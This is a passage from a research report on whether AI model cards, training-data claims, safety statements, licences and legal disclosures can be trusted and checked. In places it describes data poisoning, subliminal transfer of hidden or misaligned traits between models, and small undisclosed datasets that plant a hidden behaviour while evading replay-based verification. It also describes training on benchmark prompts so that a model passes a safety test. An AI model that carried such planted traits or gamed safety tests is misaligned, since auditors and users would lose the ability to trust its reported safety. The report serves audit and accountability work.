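A signal that is nearly useless for one email becomes very strong evidence when combined across 400 emails. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The auditor would need 87 pairs if the reference were an earlier public checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) instead of the ideal reference.

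Maini and colleagues combined 52 membership scores and applied them to up to 1,000 texts at a time. The method detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile and gave no false positives when they compared two sets of unseen texts. However, they used a lenient threshold, accepting any result with less than a 10% probability of arising by chance.

Pooled tests still need matched texts. If the two groups differ in subject or style, adding texts only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which they had inserted into the training data, and the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. *WildTrace* (2026) reports a similar problem in later training stages, where programming texts scored very differently from other texts although the model had been trained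 on neither.

An author's unpublished drafts might be suitable as unseen text, but *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that data owners seldom keep such text. It proposes generating the text instead, though generated text may differ from the original in new ways. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) proposes that owners publish watermarked rephrasings of their texts and keep other rephrasings private for later comparison. It reports no false positives on models that had not seen the data, but the method cannot be used for datasets already on the hub in their original form.

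A positive result also doesn't show how much of a dataset the developer used. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that needs only a model's answers, but it can fail if the developer used less than half of the dataset. If Heron-Mail's developer had used 5,000 of the 12,000 emails, this method might not detect the dataset. A more sensitive method could detect it and appear to confirm a card that overstated the amount.

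### Test questions that a model can complete

Clear cases of these tests refuting a developer's public statement about training data are hard to find. The closest recent case concerns Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In 2025, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's words, and it reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems.

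A model can sometimes guess an ending without having trained on the problem, so Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried the method on seven related and unrelated models with 60 recent contest problems. Given 80% of each problem, the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly, often because only a stock request such as "Find m+n" remained. Given 60%, as in the original test, they completed none. The 54.6% is therefore strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trained on many of the MATH-500 problems.

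This would contradict a claim that the training data contained no test questions, but it would not show that the developer lied. The problems had been public for years and could have been included in another dataset the developer used, as the TruthfulQA questions were in UltraFeedback.

The same study shows that further training can hide the evidence. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the fine-tuned model completed only 2.6% of the problems exactly. An auditor who tested only that model would probably have found nothing wrong.

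### Replaying parts of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer prove what the model was trained on, so that outsiders don't have to infer it. The developer gives a trusted verifier the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during the run. The verifier then makes three kinds of check.

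1. *The starting point and order.* The developer must calculate the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character in the dataset changes both. This makes it very hard to find a false dataset that leads to the same final model.
2. *Recent memory.* A model fits a text best just after training on it. The verifier samples about 1% of the data and checks that each checkpoint shows this effect for the texts that supposedly came just before it.
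3. *Replay.* The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the weights. Small differences are normal because hardware introduces some randomness.

The researchers tried several forms of cheating on a small GPT-2 model:

| What the developer does | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| Joins checkpoints from two different runs | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier data |
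| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | No sign of recent memory |
| Skips some of the stated data | Too many stated texts without signs of recent memory |
| Adds undisclosed data | Replay, if the verifier picks an affected segment |

The first two checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Replay adds computation in proportion to how much of the training the verifier repeats. The memory check cannot find undisclosed data because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test, so checking the claim that the developer used nothing else depends on replay.

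Suppose a run has 100 segments and the verifier replays 10 at random. If 50 segments contain undisclosed data, the verifier will almost certainly replay at least one of them. If only five do, the chance of missing them all is about 58%. Large additions may show up as unusual changes in the weights, but a modest amount of extra data in a few segments can go undetected. The method therefore cannot reliably detect a few copyrighted books, or a small set of examples that teaches the model a hidden behavior. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates some of its training data during the run.

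A small fine-tune like Heron-Mail probably takes little enough compute that a verifier could replay all of its training. Getting access to the customer emails would be harder, because the developer may have no right to share them. The replay would also provide no evidence about the data used to train Heron-7B. For large models, the verifier needs suitable hardware as well as the developer's confidential data and code.

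### What a checkable claim looks like

The Allen Institute for AI has published most of what a verifier would need to check the stated training data of its OLMo models. According to Shi and colleagues, complete access to the data from all three main stages of training is available only for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. A verifier can search that data for a particular text.

Anand searched OLMo 2's training data for a 15-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough, and found 183 of the 346 passages. For Qwen2.5, researchers had to infer similar overlap from the model's completions.

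The institute also offers a tool, described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same wording in training documents, and a user could open one and check its source.

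Liu and colleagues caution that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer. The tool also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that the tool often failed to identify the source of longer pieces of code after variables were renamed.

Searching also covers only the data the institute released. To test whether the model was trained on anything else, someone would have to repeat the training. Banaei and colleagues showed that outsiders can rebuild the data order and rerun one 50-billion-token stage of training, but they could not afford to repeat the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining before it.

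## What documentation errors do to safety claims

Readers of a model card's safety statement also rely on the card's other entries. They learn little from a refusal rate if the developer measured it on a different model or trained the model on the test prompts.

### Safety wording in the 500 most-downloaded models

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, 99.6% of which had a card. They report "safety-specific fields" for 376 models (75.2%). For 106 (21.2%), they found a reference to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids.

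The 21.2% does not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, because their cards do not mention it. Including Qwen would raise the share to about 40%.

The 75.2% is harder to interpret. It seems to count cards that contain at least one word from a list covering 12 kinds of risk, which the researchers based on guidance from the US standards agency NIST. By this method, 256 of the 500 models have documentation that touches on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, but the list for this category includes every word that begins with "capabilit". Similarly, "synthetic" counts towards obscene or abusive content, and "environment" towards environmental impact.

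Two invented sentences about Heron-Mail, the imaginary email model, show what such a count can miss:

| Sentence on the card | Risk categories matched |
|---|---|
| "Heron-Mail extends the capabilities of its base model with synthetic emails." | Three: weapons, information security, abusive content |
| "Heron-Mail refused 94 of 100 jailbreak prompts." | None |

Only the second sentence reports a safety test (a jailbreak prompt is one written to get around a model's refusals). Because a keyword count measures vocabulary, a card can score well even if no one ran a safety test.

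Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these words a card contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using more safety words than Qwen. Earlier surveys found that popular models had fuller cards, but the results are compatible because those surveys included models that nobody downloads, while all 500 models here are popular.

Another keyword check, in *Learning From the Best* (2026), found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports a less favorable result for one specific risk, based on a manual search for the public cards of 14 widely used image and video generators. Several, including Midjourney, had no public card. Among the rest, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections that explicitly discussed child safety and child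 sexual abuse material. The researchers caution that a developer may have safeguards it does not describe.

### Two complaints and a proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues first complain that safety sections often contain only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". Such a warning is true of almost any language model, so it can never be inaccurate, and it gives users nothing to check. A useful statement would name the test, the conditions and the failures the developer saw.

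Their second complaint is that model cards rarely record the influence of other models in any standard way. A developer may train a model on another model's answers, or use another model to judge which answers are better. The new model can then pick up the other model's refusal habits, style and biases. Chae and colleagues do not count how many of the 500 cards have either fault.

They propose a separate safety card with these main parts:

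- **Heritage:** the base model and version, any merging, and any model that generated training data, served as a teacher in distillation or judged answers.
- **Alignment:** each stage of safety training, and whether the feedback came from people or from an AI model.
- **Observed behavior:** how the model responds to direct harmful requests, rephrased requests, role-play, pressure over several turns and jailbreaks. The sample entry is "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative".
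- **Gaps:** known failures and anything the developer did not test.

The card would also ask for the size of the test set, the date, and whether a person or a model judged the answers.

Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fill in this card selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hub. Parts of the form also encourage the empty claims that the researchers criticize. For example, a developer could tick the box labeled "Resists role-play jailbreaks" without running a test.

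They make benchmark scores optional because they consider provenance more important. Provenance may be what a user most needs to know, but outsiders can rerun a benchmark much more easily than find out which model wrote the training data.

### Safety text that no longer fits the model

Under the proposed card, the developer of a derivative model may refer to the base model's safety card but may not copy it word for word, and must repeat the safety tests after any significant change.

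Without such a rule, a true sentence can become false when someone copies it. Suppose the card for Heron-7B-Instruct says, "This model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests," and the developer of Heron-Mail pastes that sentence into the new card. "This model" now means Heron-Mail, which nobody has tested. If training on helpful email replies has made Heron-Mail more compliant, it might refuse only 80 of the same requests. That difference is about four standard errors, so an auditor with the test prompts could expose the error in an afternoon.

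*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on harmless data made four widely used chat models less safe. Two of the models were from Meta, one was from Mistral and one was from Google. The researchers' collection of harmful prompts combined three public test sets with 1,400 examples from a fourth, spread evenly over 14 kinds of harm. They were developing a method to prevent the loss of safety, so they had a reason to choose conditions in which it would be visible.

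*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) covers derivatives already available for download, so it is closer to what a Hugging Face user would encounter. The researchers compared nine models in the Llama-3.2-1B family and five in the Qwen3-1.7B family with the official instruction-tuned versions. They describe the loss of safety as a supply-chain risk because an organization may reuse a derivative without repeating the original safety training.

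The researchers' averages would overstate the loss in a typical derivative because the researchers deliberately included models that developers had trained on harmful data or altered to stop them refusing. They also counted the original base model, from before instruction tuning, as a derivative.

Both studies measured changes in behavior, not how often uploaders copy safety text. Copying may be less common than leaving the text out, since Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to have shorter cards than their base models. But a user who finds nothing about safety on Heron-Mail's card may make the same mistake by following the link to Heron-7B-Instruct and assuming that its test results still apply to Heron-Mail.

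### A wrong base model and traits hidden in data

Fine-tuning can also leave a base model's fault in place. If someone discovers that a certain phrase bypasses the safety training in Heron-7B-Instruct, users will want to check every model fine-tuned from it. They will overlook Heron-Mail if its card lists the wrong base model.

A model may also pick up traits from data that another model wrote, even when the data seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

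1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student model sometimes names cats much more often than before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that the original experiments also covered misalignment, and used computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers. Its replication on public models supports the original claims, but the strength of the effect varied with the trait and the task, and one model showed almost no effect.

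Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained students from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA adapters of different sizes, using 10,000 number lists for each dataset. In the experiment with wolves, the untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers:

| Adapter rank | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

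The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers when the researchers removed the system prompt they had used in training.

The effect can still be very strong. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested the student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers. LoRA is so common that even an effect limited to it would be relevant to many models on the hub.

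Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a base model. The original study found no transfer between models with different bases, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated model families:

| Favorite animal | Qwen before | Qwen after OLMo's numbers | OLMo before | OLMo after Qwen's numbers |
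|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

If a trait had passed between the families, the students should have named the animal noticeably more often, but the largest increase was 1.3 percentage points.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite. In its experiments, traits could pass between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, and the students did not need LoRA. The models were base language models without chat training, which may explain part of the disagreement. In some cases, the frequency of particular numbers carried much of the signal, and a student could presumably learn those frequencies whatever model it started from.

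If transfer requires a shared base, a user needs to know the base of both teacher and student to judge the risk. A false base_model entry for either one could make a related pair look unrelated and lead the user to wrongly dismiss the risk. If transfer does not require a shared base, even two correct entries cannot rule it out, and the most useful fact is which model generated the training data.

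The researchers planted the traits themselves, and the measured cases here are mostly animal preferences. These cases show how a harmful trait could spread unnoticed, but none involves a real model with a false model card.

### A wrong list of datasets

When someone finds a fault in a dataset, as users did with UltraFeedback, they can trace only the models whose cards list the dataset. If developers had trained 1,000 models on a poisoned dataset (one with examples planted to make models misbehave) and declared it for 7.1% of them, the rate for the whole hub, a search of the cards would find 71 models and miss 929.

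An incomplete list of training datasets can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer might fine-tune Heron-Mail on a large collection of refusals that includes the prompts from a public safety test. The model could learn to refuse those prompts and still comply with new harmful ones. Anyone who reran the test would get the same score, so readers would need the list of datasets to find out that the model had been trained on the test prompts.

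A card can also make the opposite error and list safety data the developer never used. An auditor would struggle to disprove such an entry by examining the model's behavior, because developers can use many different datasets to train a model to refuse harmful requests.

Even an accurate list of training data may not be enough to support a safety claim if subliminal learning occurs outside the laboratory. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* warns that filtering examples by their meaning does not reliably stop malicious traits from passing to a student model. An auditor could therefore read every line of a dataset that transmits such traits and find nothing wrong.

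### Claimed scores and independent runs

Evaluation scores are the easiest claims on a model card to check. If the weights and the test are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model on the same questions. To reproduce the score, they also need the settings, such as the temperature (how randomly the model chooses words) and the maximum answer length.

Developers rarely report the settings needed to rerun a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101,955 results for 5,816 models, drawn from leaderboards, evaluation logs and other public reports. Of the combinations of model, test and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings, and 93.9% lacked the temperature.

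Developers' own reports were the least complete. The researchers compared 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model on the same test. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some developers may have given the settings in a document that the database did not capture, but a reader who has only the score still does not know them.

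Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Of the pairs with scores from several parties, 7.2% showed a difference above the study's 5% threshold. Of the 181 groups of results that different organizations had reported on exactly the same metric, 94 (51.9%) showed a difference above that threshold.

The 51.9% is not the share of developers' scores that are false. It covers few results, which come disproportionately from the most advanced models. Some groups may compare two outsiders' scores, and different settings can change a score by several points. The threshold also ignores chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two accurately reported runs will differ by more than five points about a third of the time. A large gap therefore justifies investigation, as it did with Reflection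 70B, but doesn't prove that a score is false.

Safety tests look better in one respect, which is that few have results only from the developer. Reuel and colleagues found this for 0.8% of safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% of benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). This may be because outsiders take a particular interest in safety, but it may also be because developers publish few safety scores.

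On September 22, 2026, Ghosh's *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* presented work by the EvalEval coalition and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) had already described the maintainers' quality checks for reproducibility in a public collection of tests for Inspect, the institute's evaluation software.

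The coalition's public database, Every Eval Ever, has a converter that turns Inspect's logs into a standard record. According to the project's README, reproduced on a dataset page from Arcadia Impact, a record can include who ran the test, their relationship to the developer, the software version and the settings. It can also include the model's answer to each question, so a reader can look for scoring errors without rerunning the model.

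Arcadia Impact's own results table does not give the number of questions used from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. It lists a score of 11.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.8% or zero for several other models. All these scores are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the run used only 26 questions. If so, DeepSeek-R1 answered three correctly and the models with 3.8% each answered one. A reader could easily mistake the 11.5% for a score on the whole test.

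Readers could also confuse two marks with similar names. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) presents the site's "verified" badge as proof that others can reproduce a result. EvalEval's *How to use Evaluation Cards* offers a "verified checkmark" to organizations that submit results through their own Hugging Face account. That checkmark confirms only who submitted a score, so the organization could still have calculated it wrongly. EvalEval also lets anyone report a wrong number by providing a source, and it keeps earlier versions when it makes a correction.

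### Recorded harm and possible harm

The clearest recorded harms from false or incomplete documentation are wasted work and misplaced trust. People spent time testing and hosting Reflection 70B because of its announced scores, and models trained on UltraFeedback looked more truthful than they were.

Chae and colleagues explain how poor documentation could leave users unaware that a model might behave dangerously, but they describe no case in which a wrong card led to harm. To prove that one did, an investigator would have to show that a person read the false statement, relied on it, and would otherwise have chosen differently. The investigator could not tell from download counts whether anyone read the card.

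Chae and colleagues suggest comparing how often people misuse models with more and less complete documentation, though they acknowledge that cause and effect would be hard to establish. Such a study would also count a model as well documented if its card were complete but false, so researchers would have to check the cards' accuracy before they could study the effects of false ones.

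## Licences, bills of materials and legal disclosures built on cards

People who reuse a model or dataset also rely on the licence field in its card's metadata header to learn whether they may copy the material, change it or sell a product built on it. Software tools copy this field and dataset names into inventories that companies keep for their lawyers and security teams.

A licence label is false if the owner of the material never granted that licence. A label can also be true but unsupported if the owner chose the licence but did not include its text.

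### Licences that hosting sites got wrong

The best-known early evidence of false licence labels comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Shayne Longpre. In 2023 it published an audit that traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources and compared the licences there with the entries on popular hosting sites. It reported licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50% on those sites.

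Many errors made a dataset look less restricted than it was. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that Longpre and colleagues used the term "license laundering" for datasets that a hosting site listed under more permissive terms than their creators intended. A company could then build a product on data released only for research. The audit is now three years old and covers a small part of today's hub, so its percentages are a poor guide to current error rates.

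### An audit of 124,278 supply chains

In *Permissive-Washing*, published in February 2026, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues looked for missing licence text. They studied chains in which a developer trained a model on a dataset and someone else used that model in an application. They built the chains in four steps:

1. They linked the models on Hugging Face that had at least one like, and those models' ancestors, to the declared datasets whose names they could resolve.
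2. They searched GitHub for each model's full name and found matches in 721,799 Python files.
3. A program analysed the structure of each file to confirm that the code loaded the model and did not just mention it. The researchers then discarded applications that no GitHub user had starred.
4. They kept only complete chains. This left 124,278, made up of 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

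The main audit covers the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause licence. These permissive licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the material, even commercially. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence text and keep the copyright notices.

Jewitt and colleagues downloaded each item's README and any files whose names suggested they contained licence information. They ran ScanCode, a program that compares text with more than 32,000 licences and variants, and counted a licence as present if at least 90% of its text appeared. They also looked for a copyright notice naming the owner, such as "Copyright 2024 Heron Lab".

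| | Number | Has licence text | Has copyright notice | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Of the datasets, 96.5% lacked the text of the licence named on their label, as did 95.8% of the models. The text was also missing from well-known uploads such as Anthropic's preference dataset hh-rlhf and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a language model that 907 of the applications used. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations, only seven had both the text and a notice.

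The researchers scanned every file in a sample of repositories to check whether their quicker method had overlooked licences in files with unusual names. It had missed all the licence information in 5 of 345 datasets and 8 of 364 models, which is too few to explain a gap of more than 95%.

The contrast with applications is less reliable. The researchers took the licences of models and datasets from the card's header, but GitHub projects have no such header, so they took the licences of applications from the project files. The comparison therefore excluded applications with no licence information in their files but could include datasets with only a header entry. This exaggerates the difference shown in the table, though some of it is probably real, since GitHub users usually add a LICENSE file and Hugging Face users usually type the licence into the README.

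### What the missing text means in law

Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they are not lawyers, argue that a permissive licence label is legally ambiguous without the licence text, because the text contains the permission and its conditions. They argue that reuse may then fall under ordinary copyright, which lets only the owner copy the work. They call labelling without the text "permissive washing".

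Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences, as a US appeals court did in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) and a Paris court did in *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024). In both cases, however, the defendant had broken the terms of a licence that the owner had supplied. Someone who publicly labelled a dataset "MIT" but forgot to include the licence file would presumably find it much harder to sue a user for relying on the label. The more realistic risk is that a careful company's lawyers refuse to approve the dataset, or that a user cannot pass on the licence notice because none was supplied.

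The researchers also took the few datasets and models that had both the licence text and a notice, and checked whether the same notice appeared in what people had built from them. The notice carried over to 16 of 58 models trained on such datasets (27.59%) and across 121 of 2,104 links from such models to applications (5.75%).

The 27.59% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 58 links. Even if these were independent, the true rate could be from about 18% to 40%. A model also may not have to carry its training data's notice at all. That depends on whether the weights count as a copy of the data or a work derived from it, which Jewitt and colleagues leave open.

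The 5.75% figure shows that attribution rarely reaches the application, but it is not a count of broken licences. The researchers identified applications by code that loads a model by name. Such an application often contains only the name, and each user's computer downloads the weights from Hugging Face. If the developer never redistributes the model, the condition about keeping notices may not apply.

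### One dataset in two situations

An imaginary dataset, support-mail-es, shows why the two kinds of fault need different remedies. Its uploader, maria-r, types "license: mit" in the header and adds no LICENSE file. A developer trains Heron-Mail on the emails and labels the model Apache-2.0. A small company then builds Heron-Mail into ReplyDesk, a program it sells to shops.

| | maria-r owns the emails | A retailer owns them and allowed only research |
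|---|---|---|
| Dataset card | True label, text missing | False label, text missing |
| Heron-Mail's developer | Has no notice to pass on | Has no notice, and relies on permission nobody gave |
| The company selling ReplyDesk | Cannot document its permission | May face a claim from the retailer |
| Remedy | maria-r adds the licence text and a notice | The retailer agrees, or the developer retrains without the emails |

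The cards and files are identical in both columns, so Jewitt and colleagues' method would give both datasets the same result. If maria-r added the MIT text and her own name as copyright holder, both would pass the audit. The audit can detect missing paperwork, but only someone who knows where the emails came from could discover that the label is false.

The people who sell ReplyDesk are unlikely to investigate that far. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. About 35% of users rated licence information as critical when choosing a model, compared with 49% of publishers. Only 31.4% of users traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Most people invited to the survey did not answer, and those who did may well care more about documentation than the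 average user.

### How a tool turns a card into an inventory

An AI bill of materials should let a company find every product that contains a particular model or dataset. If the retailer complained about support-mail-es, the company could search its inventories for that name.

Erfan and colleagues tested such inventories in July 2026 with a generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit. A user enters a model's name on Hugging Face, and the tool reads the header, the card's text, the configuration file and any links. It then records the results in CycloneDX, a standard machine-readable format. It does not inspect the training data or compare the weights with those of the stated base model.

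The tool also calculates a completeness score out of 100. Required fields, general metadata and basic facts about the model are worth 20 points each, information from the model card 30, and external links 10. The tool multiplies the share of fields present in each group by that group's points, adds the results and deducts a penalty if important fields are missing.

The 97,940 inventories scored 54.31 on average, with a range of 46.6 to 68.7. The tool itself fills in required fields, such as a format name and a serial number, so every inventory received the full 20 points for them, however poorly its model was documented. On average, the inventories earned only 19.51% of the points for model-card information.

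Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. A licence appeared in 73.14% of the inventories and a link to a paper in 13.5%.

Other results probably reflect the tool more than the cards. No inventory had an entry for intended use or training information, although earlier surveys found sections on both in many cards. The tool apparently fails to extract this material from ordinary prose. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear, so the average score is not a reliable measure of the cards alone.

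The top score went to 269 models, many of them quantized copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma. Someone making such a copy can reuse the original card's metadata without knowing anything about how the original was trained. The copy's inventory may still be useful, but its high score is not evidence that the uploader checked any of it.

### Complete inventories of false information

If Heron-Mail's card names the wrong base model, the generator copies that name into a valid file. The company selling ReplyDesk could then search its inventories for a base model with a known fault, find no match and wrongly conclude that its product is safe.

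The scoring method cannot penalize a developer for entering the wrong dataset. It even gives that developer points that an honest developer loses by leaving the field blank. If a company required a minimum score from its suppliers, they would have a reason to fill in the field whether or not the entry was accurate.

A bill of materials also makes information copied from a model card look more authoritative. A buyer who reads "trained on support-mail-es" in a README can see that the uploader wrote it, but the same words in a security tool's bill of materials look like the result of an inspection. A bill of materials would be less misleading if it recorded the source of each entry, for example "copied from the uploader's card" or "calculated from the weights file".

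Erfan and colleagues try to avoid the card altogether with AIBoMGen, which creates a signed inventory during training and records a hash of the data. If someone later changes the dataset or the inventory, the hash or the signature no longer matches. This would prevent many mistakes about which file a developer used, but it would not reveal that the emails in the file belong to a retailer. Developers also cannot apply it to models they have already trained. Ajibode and colleagues note that even ordinary AI bills of materials are not yet widely used.

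### The European Union's training summaries

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must use the Commission's template, and the summary should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

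The duty has applied since August 2, 2025 to models released on or after that date. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that a recent package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

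WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the duty to publish a training data summary also covers models under open-source licences, and that anyone who significantly modifies a general-purpose model must report the data used for the modification. If training continues after release, the provider must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change.

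Most small uploaders fall outside these rules, so the law does not address the missing data fields on most of the hub's cards. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggested treating a modifier as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Suppose Heron-7B was trained on 3 trillion tokens, and Heron-Mail's developer trained it three times on 12,000 emails of 300 tokens each. That is about 11 million tokens, or less than four millionths of the original amount. Heron-7B's developer would probably have to provide a summary, and Heron-Mail's would not.

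The law firm Slaughter and May explains that providers of models the law covers must publish the summary on their own website and on all the model's public distribution channels, which for many open models include Hugging Face. There is no official register of summaries. Maynard, who collected them for a personal website, found several by following links from Hugging Face model cards.

### What the summaries must contain and who checks them

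The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, a phrase the European Commission repeats in its explanatory notice. This standard mainly concerns detail. The Act addresses accuracy elsewhere, by letting the Commission fine a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can evaluate models and restrict access to them. The evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the AI Office should monitor whether providers have met their obligations but not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

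The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, adds that the office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other people's models. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful for exposing a false summary, because a developer's staff know what data they used and outsiders usually have to infer it.

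### Evidence on compliance

Providers were slow to comply. In December 2025 the advocacy group Open Future found no meaningful summary for several prominent new models. The group noted in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data in model cards. Early the next year, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only a handful of summaries, three of them from small organizations that emphasize open data (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

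The approach of enforcement seems to have had an effect. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, published a new count on August 7, 2026, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. AIAL's later update, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The number of summaries had about doubled, but the number known to be missing had more than doubled. Neither pair of figures gives an exact compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models and AIAL's list of missing summaries is preliminary.

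Most of the 38 summaries that AIAL had graded by August earned a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version. The archive changes with each crawl, so a reader cannot tell which pages the provider had. None of the providers listed the websites they had crawled themselves, although the template calls for such a list.

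It was often unclear which models a summary covered. Google published one summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that showed real differences between related models. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The only summary AIAL found from a Chinese provider was MiniMax's.

Some of the wording left little to check. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which would be true whether or not it had used the method on a particular model. AIAL considers many of the summaries too thin to satisfy the law, but the AI Office has the power to decide otherwise.

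AIAL's grades also measure completeness, not accuracy. The AI Office would need internal records or evidence from the model to catch a provider that listed invented sources.

Model cards could make the legal summaries of training data easier to find. AIAL found some only by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page. In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort and colleagues advise providers to mention the summary in the repository's README. Readers could then compare the card's account of the data with the summary's, though the same company would have written both.

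### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover matters such as the data's sources or owners, the kinds of data, and whether they include copyrighted or personal information. It must also state whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

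The law applies to systems released since January 1, 2022 that members of the public in California can use, whether or not they pay. It covers developers and models of any size. Anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use counts as a developer, and fine-tuning counts as a modification if it materially changes how the system performs. The law could therefore cover the person who made Heron-Mail, although the EU's rules almost certainly would not.

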